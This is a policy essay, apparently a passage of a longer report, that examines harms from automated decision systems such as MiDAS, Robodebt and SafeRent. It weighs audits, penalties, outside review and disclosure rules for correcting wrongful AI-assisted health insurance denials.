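Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency paid about $50 million for the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Bridge Michigan identifies the vendor as Fast Enterprises, a Colorado company. From October 2013 to August 2015, the system accused people of unemployment fraud. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines and penalties had been added automatically, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024).

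Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and that an initial state review found that 93 percent of the cases it examined were wrong. That rate covers only findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, so it does not apply to all 50,000. By then the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 findings were false, and David Blanchard, a lawyer for the accused, expected more than 35,000 people to have theirs reversed. If he was right, and each person had one case, about 70 percent of all the cases were wrong.

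The agency also used MiDAS to re-examine claims from the previous six years, some dating back to 2007. A worker accused in 2013 might therefore have needed pay records from a job that ended six years earlier.

A 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit required the state to review every fraud case the computer had generated, notify the people accused and give them time to respond. A similar order against an insurer would require it to review every denial of nursing care, including those nobody appealed.

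Compensation took much longer. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle claims that it had seized people's property without due process (State of Michigan, 2022). Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, counts about 3,000 people in the class, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The state had accused about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had lost wages or other assets on or after 9 March 2015, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than ten years after the first accusations.

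### Robodebt and the averaged income

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme took income figures from the tax office and spread them evenly over the period they covered. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA, calls this "income averaging".

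Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses his job. In each of the other 13 fortnights of the year, he truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. His earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. With that income he would have qualified for only A$50, so the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and bills him A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

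Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. For an honest claimant who worked only while off benefits, any error counts against the claimant, because averaging assigns wages to fortnights in which they earned nothing. It would favour a claimant who hid wages while on benefits and earned nothing the rest of the year.

Recipients who disagreed with the calculation had to find evidence against it. Some could not respond because of disability or distress, and private debt collectors pursued some of the debts, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Others appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which repeatedly rejected income averaging. As in Medicare Advantage, a successful appeal corrected only that person's case, and the department kept using the method. The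 scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it continued for almost three more years.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. According to a timeline in The Conversation, it settled a class action in November 2020 by agreeing to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest. It also cancelled the debts that relied on averaging.

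A public inquiry, the Royal Commission, then uncovered evidence that the claimants did not have when they settled. After seeing it, they no longer considered the settlement fair and asked a court to set it aside, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). The government agreed to pay another A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports about 125,000 recipients, so compensation would average A$3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

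### Scores for prospective tenants

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score for each rental applicant, so the landlord is the buyer and the applicant is the person affected. In 2022, applicants in Massachusetts sued the company because its score ignored housing vouchers, which public authorities use to pay part of a tenant's rent. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the applicants, says vouchers cover more than 73 percent of the rent on average and that landlords could not adjust the score.

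If a tenant without a voucher stops paying rent on a $2,000-a-month flat, the landlord loses $2,000 a month. If a tenant with a voucher stops paying, the housing authority still sends about $1,460, and the landlord loses about $540. A score that leaves out the voucher rates the two tenants as equally risky if they have the same credit history.

The landlord does not profit from this mistake, and may turn away someone whose rent is largely guaranteed. But another applicant will usually take the flat, so the landlord loses little and never learns whether the rejected applicant would have paid. Landlords do see the unpaid rent when they accept a bad tenant, just as insurers notice wrongful approvals more easily than wrongful denials.

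SafeRent argued that it was not responsible because landlords made the final decision. The judge refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. Health insurers make a similar argument when they point to the physician who signs a denial.

SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, so no court decided whether its scores were discriminatory. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) covers Black and Hispanic voucher holders whom landlords had turned down because of their scores since May 2020. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for a voucher holder or recommend accepting or declining one. According to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024), landlords must certify that an applicant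 has no voucher before they receive a score. Outsiders must validate any new score SafeRent develops for voucher holders, whereas most of the state insurance laws let insurers test their own tools.

### Mistakes without a profit

| System | Faulty decisions began | Remedy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | 2016 | Supreme Court upheld an order against the system, November 2017 | Under 2 years |
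| MiDAS | October 2013 | $20 million settlement approved, January 2024 | Over 10 years |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Refunds agreed, November 2020; more compensation approved, June 2026 | 5 and 11 years |
| SafeRent | By May 2020 | $2.275 million settlement approved, November 2024 | Over 4 years |

In the three public cases, the government could still gain from an error. Arkansas spent less when it cut a person's hours, and Michigan and Australia collected money that people did not owe. In the payoff formula, C was positive, but no official or shareholder kept the gain.

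Haste and disregard for the law explain more of what went wrong in Australia. In the preface to the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes criticised how the scheme was rushed in with little interest in whether it was legal. She also described public servants going to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality, so even if it began as an honest legal mistake, it did not remain one. A savings target can evidently put pressure on staff even when nobody makes a profit.

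Governments also differ from insurers in who pays when a mistake is discovered. Australia's A$2.4 billion came from taxpayers, not from the officials who designed Robodebt. Proposals to make insurers liable for wrongful denials rely on managers caring about the company's losses, and that assumption is weaker for a government department.

Public agencies' mistakes may be easier to expose than insurers' mistakes. Robodebt sent each person a demand for a specific sum, and the Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. A patient refused a nursing stay may accept that the insurer was right, and no inquiry of that scale has examined a health insurer's software. But these four cases are known because someone exposed them, so they cannot show how often public agencies' mistakes remain hidden or whether insurers make more mistakes.

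### Who had to prove a withdrawal

A bank customer cannot easily prove that she did not make a cash-machine withdrawal. Dorothy Judd disputed several withdrawals with Citibank in the United States, and the bank insisted that she must have made them. The judge ruled that the bank could not simply claim its system was infallible, because that placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. US rules then required banks to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless they could prove that the customer was attempting fraud.

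British banks told customers that nobody could withdraw money without the card and its PIN, so anyone who disputed a withdrawal must be lying, mistaken or the victim of a friend or relative. *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, by the computer scientist Ross Anderson (1993), describes a woman in Hastings whose bank refused to believe her after a clerk issued an extra card on her account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank learned the truth only because the clerk confessed. In another case, a bank had a police constable prosecuted for attempted deception after he disputed six withdrawals totalling £460, and a court convicted him.

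Anderson writes in *Liability and Computer Security* that even the banks admitted an error rate of one in 34,000 transactions. At that rate, Britain's roughly one billion cash-machine transactions a year would have included about 30,000 errors.

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, reports that American banks suffered much less fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks also spent less on security, but more effectively. He argues that British bank staff became careless because they knew managers would dismiss complaints.

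He reported that British banks protected PINs with special hardware, while most American banks used ordinary software encryption. He concluded that British banks bought the hardware mainly so they could point to it in disputes. Requiring a physician's signature could similarly make an insurer's denial easier to defend without making it more accurate.

British bankers had predicted that automatic refunds would lead to a huge number of false claims. Anderson found that false claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

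The comparison has several weaknesses. Anderson gathered much of his evidence by interviewing former bank employees and criminals and reading statements from fraud victims, while advising customers who were suing British banks. This helps explain how fraud happens but is a poor way to measure how much there is, and the papers give no comparable fraud rates for the two countries. If British banks blamed customers for real fraud, their records would also have understated it. Encryption hardware is also only one part of security spending.

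Countries also differ in ways other than who bears the burden of proof. Italy had the worst card forgery, which Anderson attributed to fake cash machines and to real ones that were not connected to the banks' computers. Machine design and criminals' habits could also explain some of the gap between Britain and America. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, write only that the cause "appears to have been" moral hazard.

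Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* compares types of crime by who usually bears the loss. In 2023, Americans reported losses to the FBI of $11.5 billion from crimes where victims usually bear the cost, such as fake investments, and $628 million from crimes where banks and other intermediaries usually do, such as credit card fraud. Liability may not explain all of the gap, because the crimes are very different and people whose bank has refunded them have less reason to report a loss.

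### Refunds for scam victims in Britain

Britain changed its rules in October 2024, which allows a comparison within one country. Banks and other payment firms must now reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so both have a reason to stop the fraud.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of authorised push payment scams was about 21 percent lower in the first year of the reimbursement scheme than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence that customers became reckless, though only 24 percent of consumers surveyed knew about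 the policy.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison. They emphasized that losses fell most at firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, where the new incentive was strongest. But unusually high rates often fall on their own, so this pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Some criminals may also have moved to payments the rule did not cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

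UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, objects that the first year's figures are incomplete because victims of investment and romance scams may take a long time to realise what has happened. The evaluation acknowledges that it cannot measure the effect on these long-running scams. UK Finance also complains that only banks reimburse victims, although most scams begin online or by phone.

A bank can refund £200 and leave the customer with about as much money as before. Paying for missed nursing days does not restore a patient's health, so a refund rule copied from banking would make an insurer return the money it saved without compensating the patient for most of the harm.

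## Making the buyer find and pay for errors

Any scheme that charges insurers for their mistakes needs a way to find those mistakes, because a patient who accepts a wrongful denial doesn't report it. American banks, by contrast, could refund disputed withdrawals because customers reported them. Some proposals would find insurers' errors through audits, outside review, published figures or software tests. Others would make errors more expensive for insurers through fines, compensation, ratings or changes to vendors' fees.

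### Auditing denials that nobody appealed

Independent physicians could read a random sample of each insurer's denials, including those that nobody appealed. In a simple random sample, the number of files they need is:

Files = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the expected share of wrongful denials, E is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. With p at 13 percent, the rate HHS OIG estimated for 2019, and E at two percentage points, the formula gives about 1,100 files. A margin of one point would require about 4,300. If half of the denials were wrong, the two-point margin would require about 2,400.

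The number of files an audit needs depends little on the insurer's size. An audit needs about 1,050 files for an insurer with 34,000 denials and about 700 for one with 2,000. If the physicians' time cost $500 a file, auditing 1,100 denials at each of 19 insurers would cost about $10 million. The nursing admissions that UnitedHealthcare refused in 2022 were worth about $476 million at $14,000 each.

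Some states already do this in Medicaid, which mostly runs through private plans. MACPAC's *Denials and Appeals in Medicaid Managed Care* (2024) reports that 13 of 37 states regularly checked whether denials were clinically appropriate. These states found that plans had wrongly refused hospital stays, drug treatment and health screening for children. MACPAC, which advises Congress on Medicaid, recommended making such audits compulsory. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that this would add less than $500 million to federal spending over ten years. HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* makes a similar recommendation, which the office lists as unimplemented.

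An audit usually comes too late to help the patients whose denials it reviews. It also depends on physicians who sometimes disagree, and a larger sample does not remove their errors. If 13 percent of denials are wrong and the auditors misjudge one file in 20, in either direction, they will report an error rate of nearly 17 percent, because there are many more correct denials to misjudge than wrongful ones. An insurer could fairly object to a fine calculated from that figure. Auditors could estimate how much they misjudge by giving some files to two physicians separately and publishing how often they disagree.

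Software might help auditors find more errors per file they read. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) describes a prototype that predicts the outcome of appeals, and suggests that a model that predicts which appeals deserve to succeed could help regulators check insurers' decisions. If such a model flagged a fifth of denials and that fifth contained half the errors, about one in three flagged denials would be wrong, compared with one in 12 of the rest. Auditors would still have to read some unflagged files to catch errors the model misses.

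### Sending every denial to an outsider

The automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage covers only denials that the plan has upheld on appeal. On the June 2024 figures, that is about nine of every 1,000 refused nursing admissions.

A stronger version would send denials to an outside physician without waiting for the patient to act. A 2023 California bill would have required insurers to submit each denial of mental health or addiction treatment for people up to age 26 to the state's reviewers within 24 hours. It stalled in committee, as did a similar bill in 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 363* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB294*, the 2024 bill, records that the state's reviewers were overturning 79 percent of the decisions they saw on young people's mental health. Automatic review would probably produce a lower overturn rate, because it would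 include families who had no strong reason to appeal.

Unlike an audit, automatic review can correct the decision while the patient still needs the care. At $500 a file, outside review of 34,000 nursing refusals would cost $17 million. If 13 percent were wrong, that would be about $3,800 for each patient who regained coverage. The main difficulty is time, because a patient waiting in hospital needs an answer within a day or two, but appeals over nursing admissions have taken about six days. A compulsory wait could also harm patients who would rather go home.

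MACPAC recommended that Medicaid patients normally choose whether to have an outside review, with states free to make it automatic for critical services or vulnerable people. Choice alone may achieve little. Fourteen of the 37 states offered outside review in 2019, and reviewers fully or partly overturned 46 percent of the denials they considered, but KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs* notes that few patients used it. For Medicare Advantage, automatic review of refusals to patients with dementia would be a sensible start, because they are among the least able to appeal.

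### Rates for each contractor and tool

HHS OIG wants CMS to collect a record of every prior authorization request, including the service and the contractor that handled it. If each record also listed any software the reviewer used, researchers could compare similar requests that passed through different tools. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators require insurers to disclose which tools they used, how they applied them and what results followed. According to the same brief, fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors when they have used AI.

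Medicaid may move in this direction. In May 2026 MACPAC voted to suggest that states write disclosure of automation into their contracts with health plans, Healthcare Dive reports. The Congressional Budget Office found that the commission's four recommendations on automation would have no direct effect on spending, according to Becker's *4 recommendations to bring oversight to AI-driven prior auth*.

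Published denial and overturn rates are easy to misread. Suppose two plans each receive 1,000 requests and refuse the same 120 patients. One reviews every request and reports a denial rate of 12 percent. The other stops requiring approval for the 500 simplest requests, which halves doctors' paperwork, but reports 24 percent. A plan can also lower its overturn rate by upholding wrong denials on appeal. Regulators would need both rates, the number of requests and an audit of a sample of decisions.

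Few members may ever look at the figures. Officials in one state told MACPAC that the public seemed largely to ignore their report on denials, though the officials found the data useful for supervising plans. Journalists, however, have used the first national figures. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg analysis of data that insurers had to publish for 2025. Five large insurers refused more than 10 percent of standard requests in most of their Medicare, Medicaid and individual-market plans, and patients won about half of their appeals. The analysis could identify plans with unusual results, but not the software or contractor behind them.

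### Testing before purchase

An insurer could refuse to buy a tool until the vendor had shown how often the tool errs, in which direction and for which patients. Mello and colleagues recommend such checks before adoption and continued monitoring afterwards. They recommend the closest scrutiny for tools that could wrongly indicate that a request does not qualify. They report that many insurers do not document the accuracy of their models. One large insurer had about 1,000 AI tools, too many for meaningful oversight.

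*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, published in June 2026, shows what a buyer might learn. The researchers wrote 222 cases from South Korea's coverage rules for gynaecological cancer drugs, and specialists checked them. The correct answer to each was eligible, ineligible or impossible to determine from the information given. Six language models using the official guidelines were right in 77.9 to 88.7 percent of cases. They correctly classified 86.5 to 98.6 percent of the eligible and ineligible cases, but only 44.6 to 70.3 percent of those that lacked enough information.

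The third result matters most for coverage decisions, because a reviewer who receives an incomplete file should ask for the missing notes. A vendor that tested only complete files would miss this weakness. A buyer could also require the vendor to report wrongful denials at the cutoff the insurer plans to use.

The correct answers for the test cases should come from independent clinicians, not from the insurer's past decisions. But an insurer has little reason to pay for a test that might show that it should approve more care. For Medicare Advantage, the government could supply the test cases, since it pays the plans and has an interest in members receiving the care it has paid for.

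### Outside access to the models

Researchers could find more errors if they could examine the tools themselves. Obermeyer's team found the racial bias in hospitals' software only because it could compare the software's scores with patients' health. Outsiders could compare nH Predict's forecasts with patients' later medical records without seeing the source code.

Insurers can reasonably object that medical records are private and that publishing a model would teach doctors which words produce an approval. A regulator could let a few researchers work with the data on secure computers and publish only totals. But this would not let a patient challenge an individual decision, and it would help little if the researchers needed the insurer's consent to publish unfavourable results.

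### How large a penalty would have to be

A company that often escapes liability for the harm it causes may not change its behaviour if it only compensates the few victims who catch it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that its total payment should equal the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. If a company is held liable one time in four, it should pay $4,000 for each $1,000 of harm it is found to have caused, so that it pays $1,000 on average for every $1,000 of harm it causes. If it is always held liable, it should pay only for the harm.

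The same arithmetic gives the payment that would cancel an insurer's gain from refusals. In the earlier example, each refused nursing stay saves $14,000, and insurers reverse 17.1 percent of refusals. To break even, an insurer must lose $14,000 ÷ 0.171, or about $82,000, on each reversal. It already loses the $14,000 saving when it reverses, so the extra payment would be about $68,000, ignoring the cost of handling appeals.

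The table keeps the overturn rate at 95 percent and varies the share of patients who appeal.

| Appeal rate | Denials reversed | Extra payment that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75% | $281,000 |
| 18% | 17.1% | $68,000 |
| 36% | 34.2% | $27,000 |
| 50% | 47.5% | $15,500 |
| 100% | 95% | $700 |

Doubling the appeal rate cuts the payment by 60 percent, so making appeals easier can replace much of a large fine. The reduction would be smaller if the additional appeals were weaker. If everyone appealed and 60 percent won, the payment would have to be $9,300.

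But the $68,000 cancels the insurer's gain on the average denial, not on each wrongful one. Suppose one patient has only a 30 percent chance of qualifying for a nursing stay, but has a determined family and a 60 percent chance of appealing. If appeals are decided correctly, refusing her costs the insurer about $700 on average, so it would approve a stay that is probably unjustified. A second patient certainly qualifies, but lives alone and has a 5 percent chance of appealing. The insurer gains about $9,900 on average by refusing him.

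The penalty would also give insurers more reason to fight appeals. At present, spending $5,000 on lawyers to defend a denial pays off only if it lowers the chance of reversal by at least 36 percentage points. With the $68,000 payment, a reduction of six points would be enough. Preventing an appeal would be worth about $78,000 to the insurer. That incentive is dangerous because, according to MACPAC, advocates and others have already described plan representatives discouraging patients from appealing.

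Random audits avoid these problems because an insurer cannot influence which files the auditors draw. Suppose a wrongful denial does $40,000 of harm, and auditors read 1,100 of an insurer's 34,000 denials and find that 143 were wrong. Each audited file represents about 31 denials, so the rule would charge the insurer $1.24 million for each wrongful denial found, or $177 million in total. For each denial, the insurer would expect to pay $40,000 multiplied by the chance that the denial was wrongful. It would save money only by refusing patients with less than a 35 percent chance of qualifying, the cutoff that accounts for the patient's harm.

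The size of the charge depends on a harm figure that nobody has measured for nursing care. Sampling error alone would move the total by about $27 million in either direction, and insurers would dispute each of the 143 files. A regulator could reduce the unfairness by charging for the lower end of the estimated range, though the charge would then be somewhat too weak.

### Paying patients and letting them sue

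Any of these payments could go to the patient, the government or both. Paying patients gives them a reason to appeal and compensates them for days of lost care. But if patients received the full $68,000, some would file appeals they had no real chance of winning, and some might ask their doctors to request care they did not need. A smaller sum for each day of delay would compensate the patient, and the rest of the penalty could pay for audits.

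Payments that depend on appeals would also favour people who find it easier to complain. MACPAC cites a study by Miranda Yaver in which each additional $25,000 of annual income was associated with a 4 percent greater likelihood of appealing. Payments that follow a random audit would reach poorer patients as readily as richer ones, provided the regulator sends the money without requiring a claim.

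Congress could instead let patients sue for the harm a denial causes, by changing ERISA and the Medicare law that displaces most state claims. Courts could then consider injuries that a fixed payment ignores, such as a second broken hip. Ordinary compensation would still deter insurers only weakly if few people sued. If one in 20 wrongly refused patients won $40,000, the insurer would expect to pay $2,000 for a denial that saved it $14,000. Polinsky and Shavell's rule would multiply the award by 20, to $800,000, but many states cap punitive damages.

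Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, and lawyers would choose patients with dramatic injuries over those who lost ten days of therapy. Insurers might respond by approving almost anything that could lead to a large lawsuit. Some of that care would be useless, and members or taxpayers would eventually pay for it.

### A bill to fine insurers for reversals

California legislators considered Senate Bill 363, which would have fined insurers when outside reviewers reversed too many of their decisions. It would have applied to insurers with at least ten outside reviews in a year. If reviewers reversed more than half of the decisions they reviewed in a broad category of care, each reversal above that half would have been a separate violation. The fines started at $25,000 for the first violation, rose to between $50,000 and $200,000 for the second, and were at least $500,000 for each one after that.

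In 2023 patients won 72 percent of the 2,838 cases that went to the state's main health plan regulator, according to the California Assembly Committee on Health. Reviewers overturned 51 percent of the denials, and the plans reversed another 21 percent after the patient applied for review. The bill counted both kinds of reversal. An insurer with 100 reviews would have owed at least $10 million if 72 ended in reversal, and nothing if 50 did.

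The bill would have counted a plan's reversals only after the patient had asked for outside review, which would have encouraged plans to correct mistakes earlier, in their own complaints process. That would have helped only the patients who complained. A plan could also have stayed below the threshold by making it harder to reach the outside reviewers.

The insurers' associations argued that the fines would punish honest differences of clinical opinion. America's Physician Groups, whose members sometimes carry financial risk for patients' care, made the stronger objection that the bill did not account for how many denials each organisation had issued. An insurer that denied 1,000 requests and lost 12 of 20 reviews would pay a fine, while one that denied 100,000 and lost 10 of 20 would not, although it might have made far more mistakes.

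The state Senate passed the bill, but an Assembly committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 363*. An earlier version included fines of $1 million per case for repeated violations and would not have covered Medicare or employers' self-insured plans, KFF Health News reported.

### Ratings that count a plan's own reversals

A Medicare Advantage plan's star rating would reflect more of the plan's mistakes if it counted the plan's own reversals as well as its losses before the independent review entity. For nursing admissions in June 2024, this change would have added about 21 reversals per 1,000 requests.

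If a plan's own reversals counted the same as those ordered by the outside reviewer, however, the plan would have less reason to admit a mistake. Suppose it expects to lose 90 percent of a type of case before the reviewer. Reversing the denial itself would add one error to its record, while contesting the case would add 0.9 on average, so the plan would have a reason to make the patient wait. If its own reversal counted as half an error, the plan would protect its rating by reversing whenever it had more than a 50 percent chance of losing.

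The rating should also exclude reversals that followed new evidence. Insurers would then have a reason to describe every reversal that way, so auditors would have to check a sample of the explanations.

### Coverage during an appeal

If a Medicaid plan cuts a service it had already approved, patients can ask to keep receiving it until the appeal ends, which could shift the cost of delay from the patient to the plan. They normally have to ask within ten days of the date on the notice. MACPAC found that notices often arrived late, that many patients did not know about this right, and that some feared having to repay the cost if they lost. It found no case in which a plan had demanded repayment.

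These findings come mainly from interviews and from focus groups with 22 patients and carers, most of them recruited through organisations that help people with appeals. They show how patients lose the protection but not how many do. Plans and state officials could not say how many people used the protection. MACPAC recommended a longer deadline, which the Congressional Budget Office did not expect to substantially affect the federal budget.

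A similar right in Medicare Advantage would help patients like Lokken, whose plan stopped paying during a stay. A patient who remains in a nursing facility during an appeal risks a bill of hundreds of dollars a day. If the plan had to pay until the appeal was decided, each day of delay would cost it about $520, giving it a reason to send the records promptly.

Patients who were ready to leave would also have a reason to appeal, since they would gain a few free days. If the 227,000 fast-track appeals of 2022 had each added three paid days, the cost would have been about $350 million. Quick decisions would limit that cost. The right would do little for a patient whose plan had refused admission, because there would be no approved care to continue.

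### Exemptions for doctors

An insurer can exempt doctors from review if it nearly always approves their requests, as the WISeR trial does for those with a 90 percent approval rate on at least ten requests. This prevents wrongful denials of their requests and saves the insurer the cost of reviewing requests it would have approved anyway.

Ten requests are too few to identify careful doctors reliably. If nine in ten of a doctor's requests qualify on average and the reviewers are always right, she still has a 26 percent chance of missing the target. A doctor whose requests qualify only eight times in ten has a 38 percent chance of meeting it. With 100 requests, the second doctor's chance would fall below 1 percent, but many doctors do not order that many of one procedure.

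If the threshold were based on final decisions after appeal, a company that earns money from refusals would find it harder to keep a good doctor below it. Exempt doctors might later become less careful, so the insurer would need to check a small sample of their requests.

### Vendors' fees and contracts

A vendor that earns a share of savings could lose part of its fee when audits find wrongful denials. Taking back the fee only on the files that auditors read would have little effect. Suppose a vendor earns $970 for each of 10,000 requests it refuses, and auditors find 130 wrongful denials in a sample of 1,000. Taking back the fees for those 130 would cost the vendor $126,000 of its $9.7 million. Taking back 13 percent of all its fees, to match the error rate in the sample, would cost it about $1.3 million.

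Even the larger deduction only removes the vendor's profit from wrongful denials. To make the vendor spend money on preventing errors, the contract would have to deduct more than the fee. Vendors might then charge more or deny only the clearest cases. That could be an improvement, although some wasteful care would be approved.

A Medicare Advantage insurer that keeps $14,000 from each refused nursing stay has little reason to write a contract that punishes its vendor for refusing too many. CMS could require such terms by rule, including the right to audit the vendor and see its cutoffs. Mello and colleagues also propose having insurers attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals. In harder cases, a medical professional would read the file without an AI summary recommending denial, even if that saved less time.

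### Letters written by AI

Patients and doctors are beginning to use the same technology as insurers. Language models can search a medical record, match it to the insurer's criteria and draft a request or an appeal within minutes. If that raises the appeal rate, insurers will gain less from denials, even without a new law.

The published tests mostly measure how good the letters look. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three commercial models wrote letters requesting approval for 45 scenarios across several specialties. The letters scored above 97 percent on average, and the researchers detected no invented clinical facts. But the letters lacked six kinds of administrative detail that would have to come from other records. Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026), in *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*,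 had ChatGPT-5 write letters for 29 kidney-care scenarios and graded their correctness and reasoning. Neither study sent the letters to insurers, so neither shows whether they win approvals.

Good writing may also matter less than whether anyone files an appeal. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* notes that some reviewers barely consider the letters, so a generic letter may do no harm. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, a patient-advocacy newsletter, cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance. About 21 percent reported a denial in their household during the past year, and only about half of those appealed. That appeal rate is well above the 18 percent for refused nursing admissions, though the survey relied on people's memories, covered a different group and may have counted less formal challenges.

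Tools that choose which denials to contest could repeat insurers' mistakes. Mello and colleagues warn that a tool may base its prediction of success on the insurer's past behavior. If an insurer wrongly upholds almost every denial of one treatment, the tool will advise doctors against appealing, which makes it more profitable for the insurer to keep upholding those denials.

### When both sides automate

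Insurers have adopted AI quickly too. Mello and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of large insurers by state regulators in which 37 percent reported using it for prior authorization and 44 percent for processing claims. If software can write or reject an appeal for a few cents, both sides may buy more and better software without changing who gets care. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) calls this an "automation arms race" in which both sides profit while total costs rise.

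Early reports point that way. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) is based on a private workshop that a research institute held in January 2026 with hospitals, insurers, technology companies and officials. According to Healthcare Economist's (2026) summary of the findings, the cost of each prior authorization request is falling, but the number of exchanges is growing, and AI helps most with the simplest cases. One participant from the provider side complained, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." Axios' *AI's unintended consequences* says the evidence so far shows higher costs and fiercer payment disputes. A workshop can identify a trend but not measure the effect on national spending.

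The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers and so has a stake in the dispute, attributes about $942 million in extra spending over two years to AI-backed billing tools, according to LaPointe (2026), *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The association found no matching increase in treatment, which it would expect if patients were sicker. The companies that sell the tools say they are correcting years of incomplete records. Both explanations could be partly right, and finding out how much of the spending each accounts for would require independent reviewers to compare the bills with the patients' charts.

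Automated appeals could still be worth their cost. Suppose AI letters double the number of appeals from 180 to 360 for every 1,000 refused nursing stays, and each appeal costs the two sides a combined $200. The additional appeals cost $36,000. If 95 percent succeed, as appeals did in June 2024, 171 more patients get their care at an administrative cost of about $210 each. If only 10 percent succeed, 18 more patients get care at $2,000 each. If persuasive letters also lead insurers to approve unjustified requests, the payer will bear the cost of those approvals.
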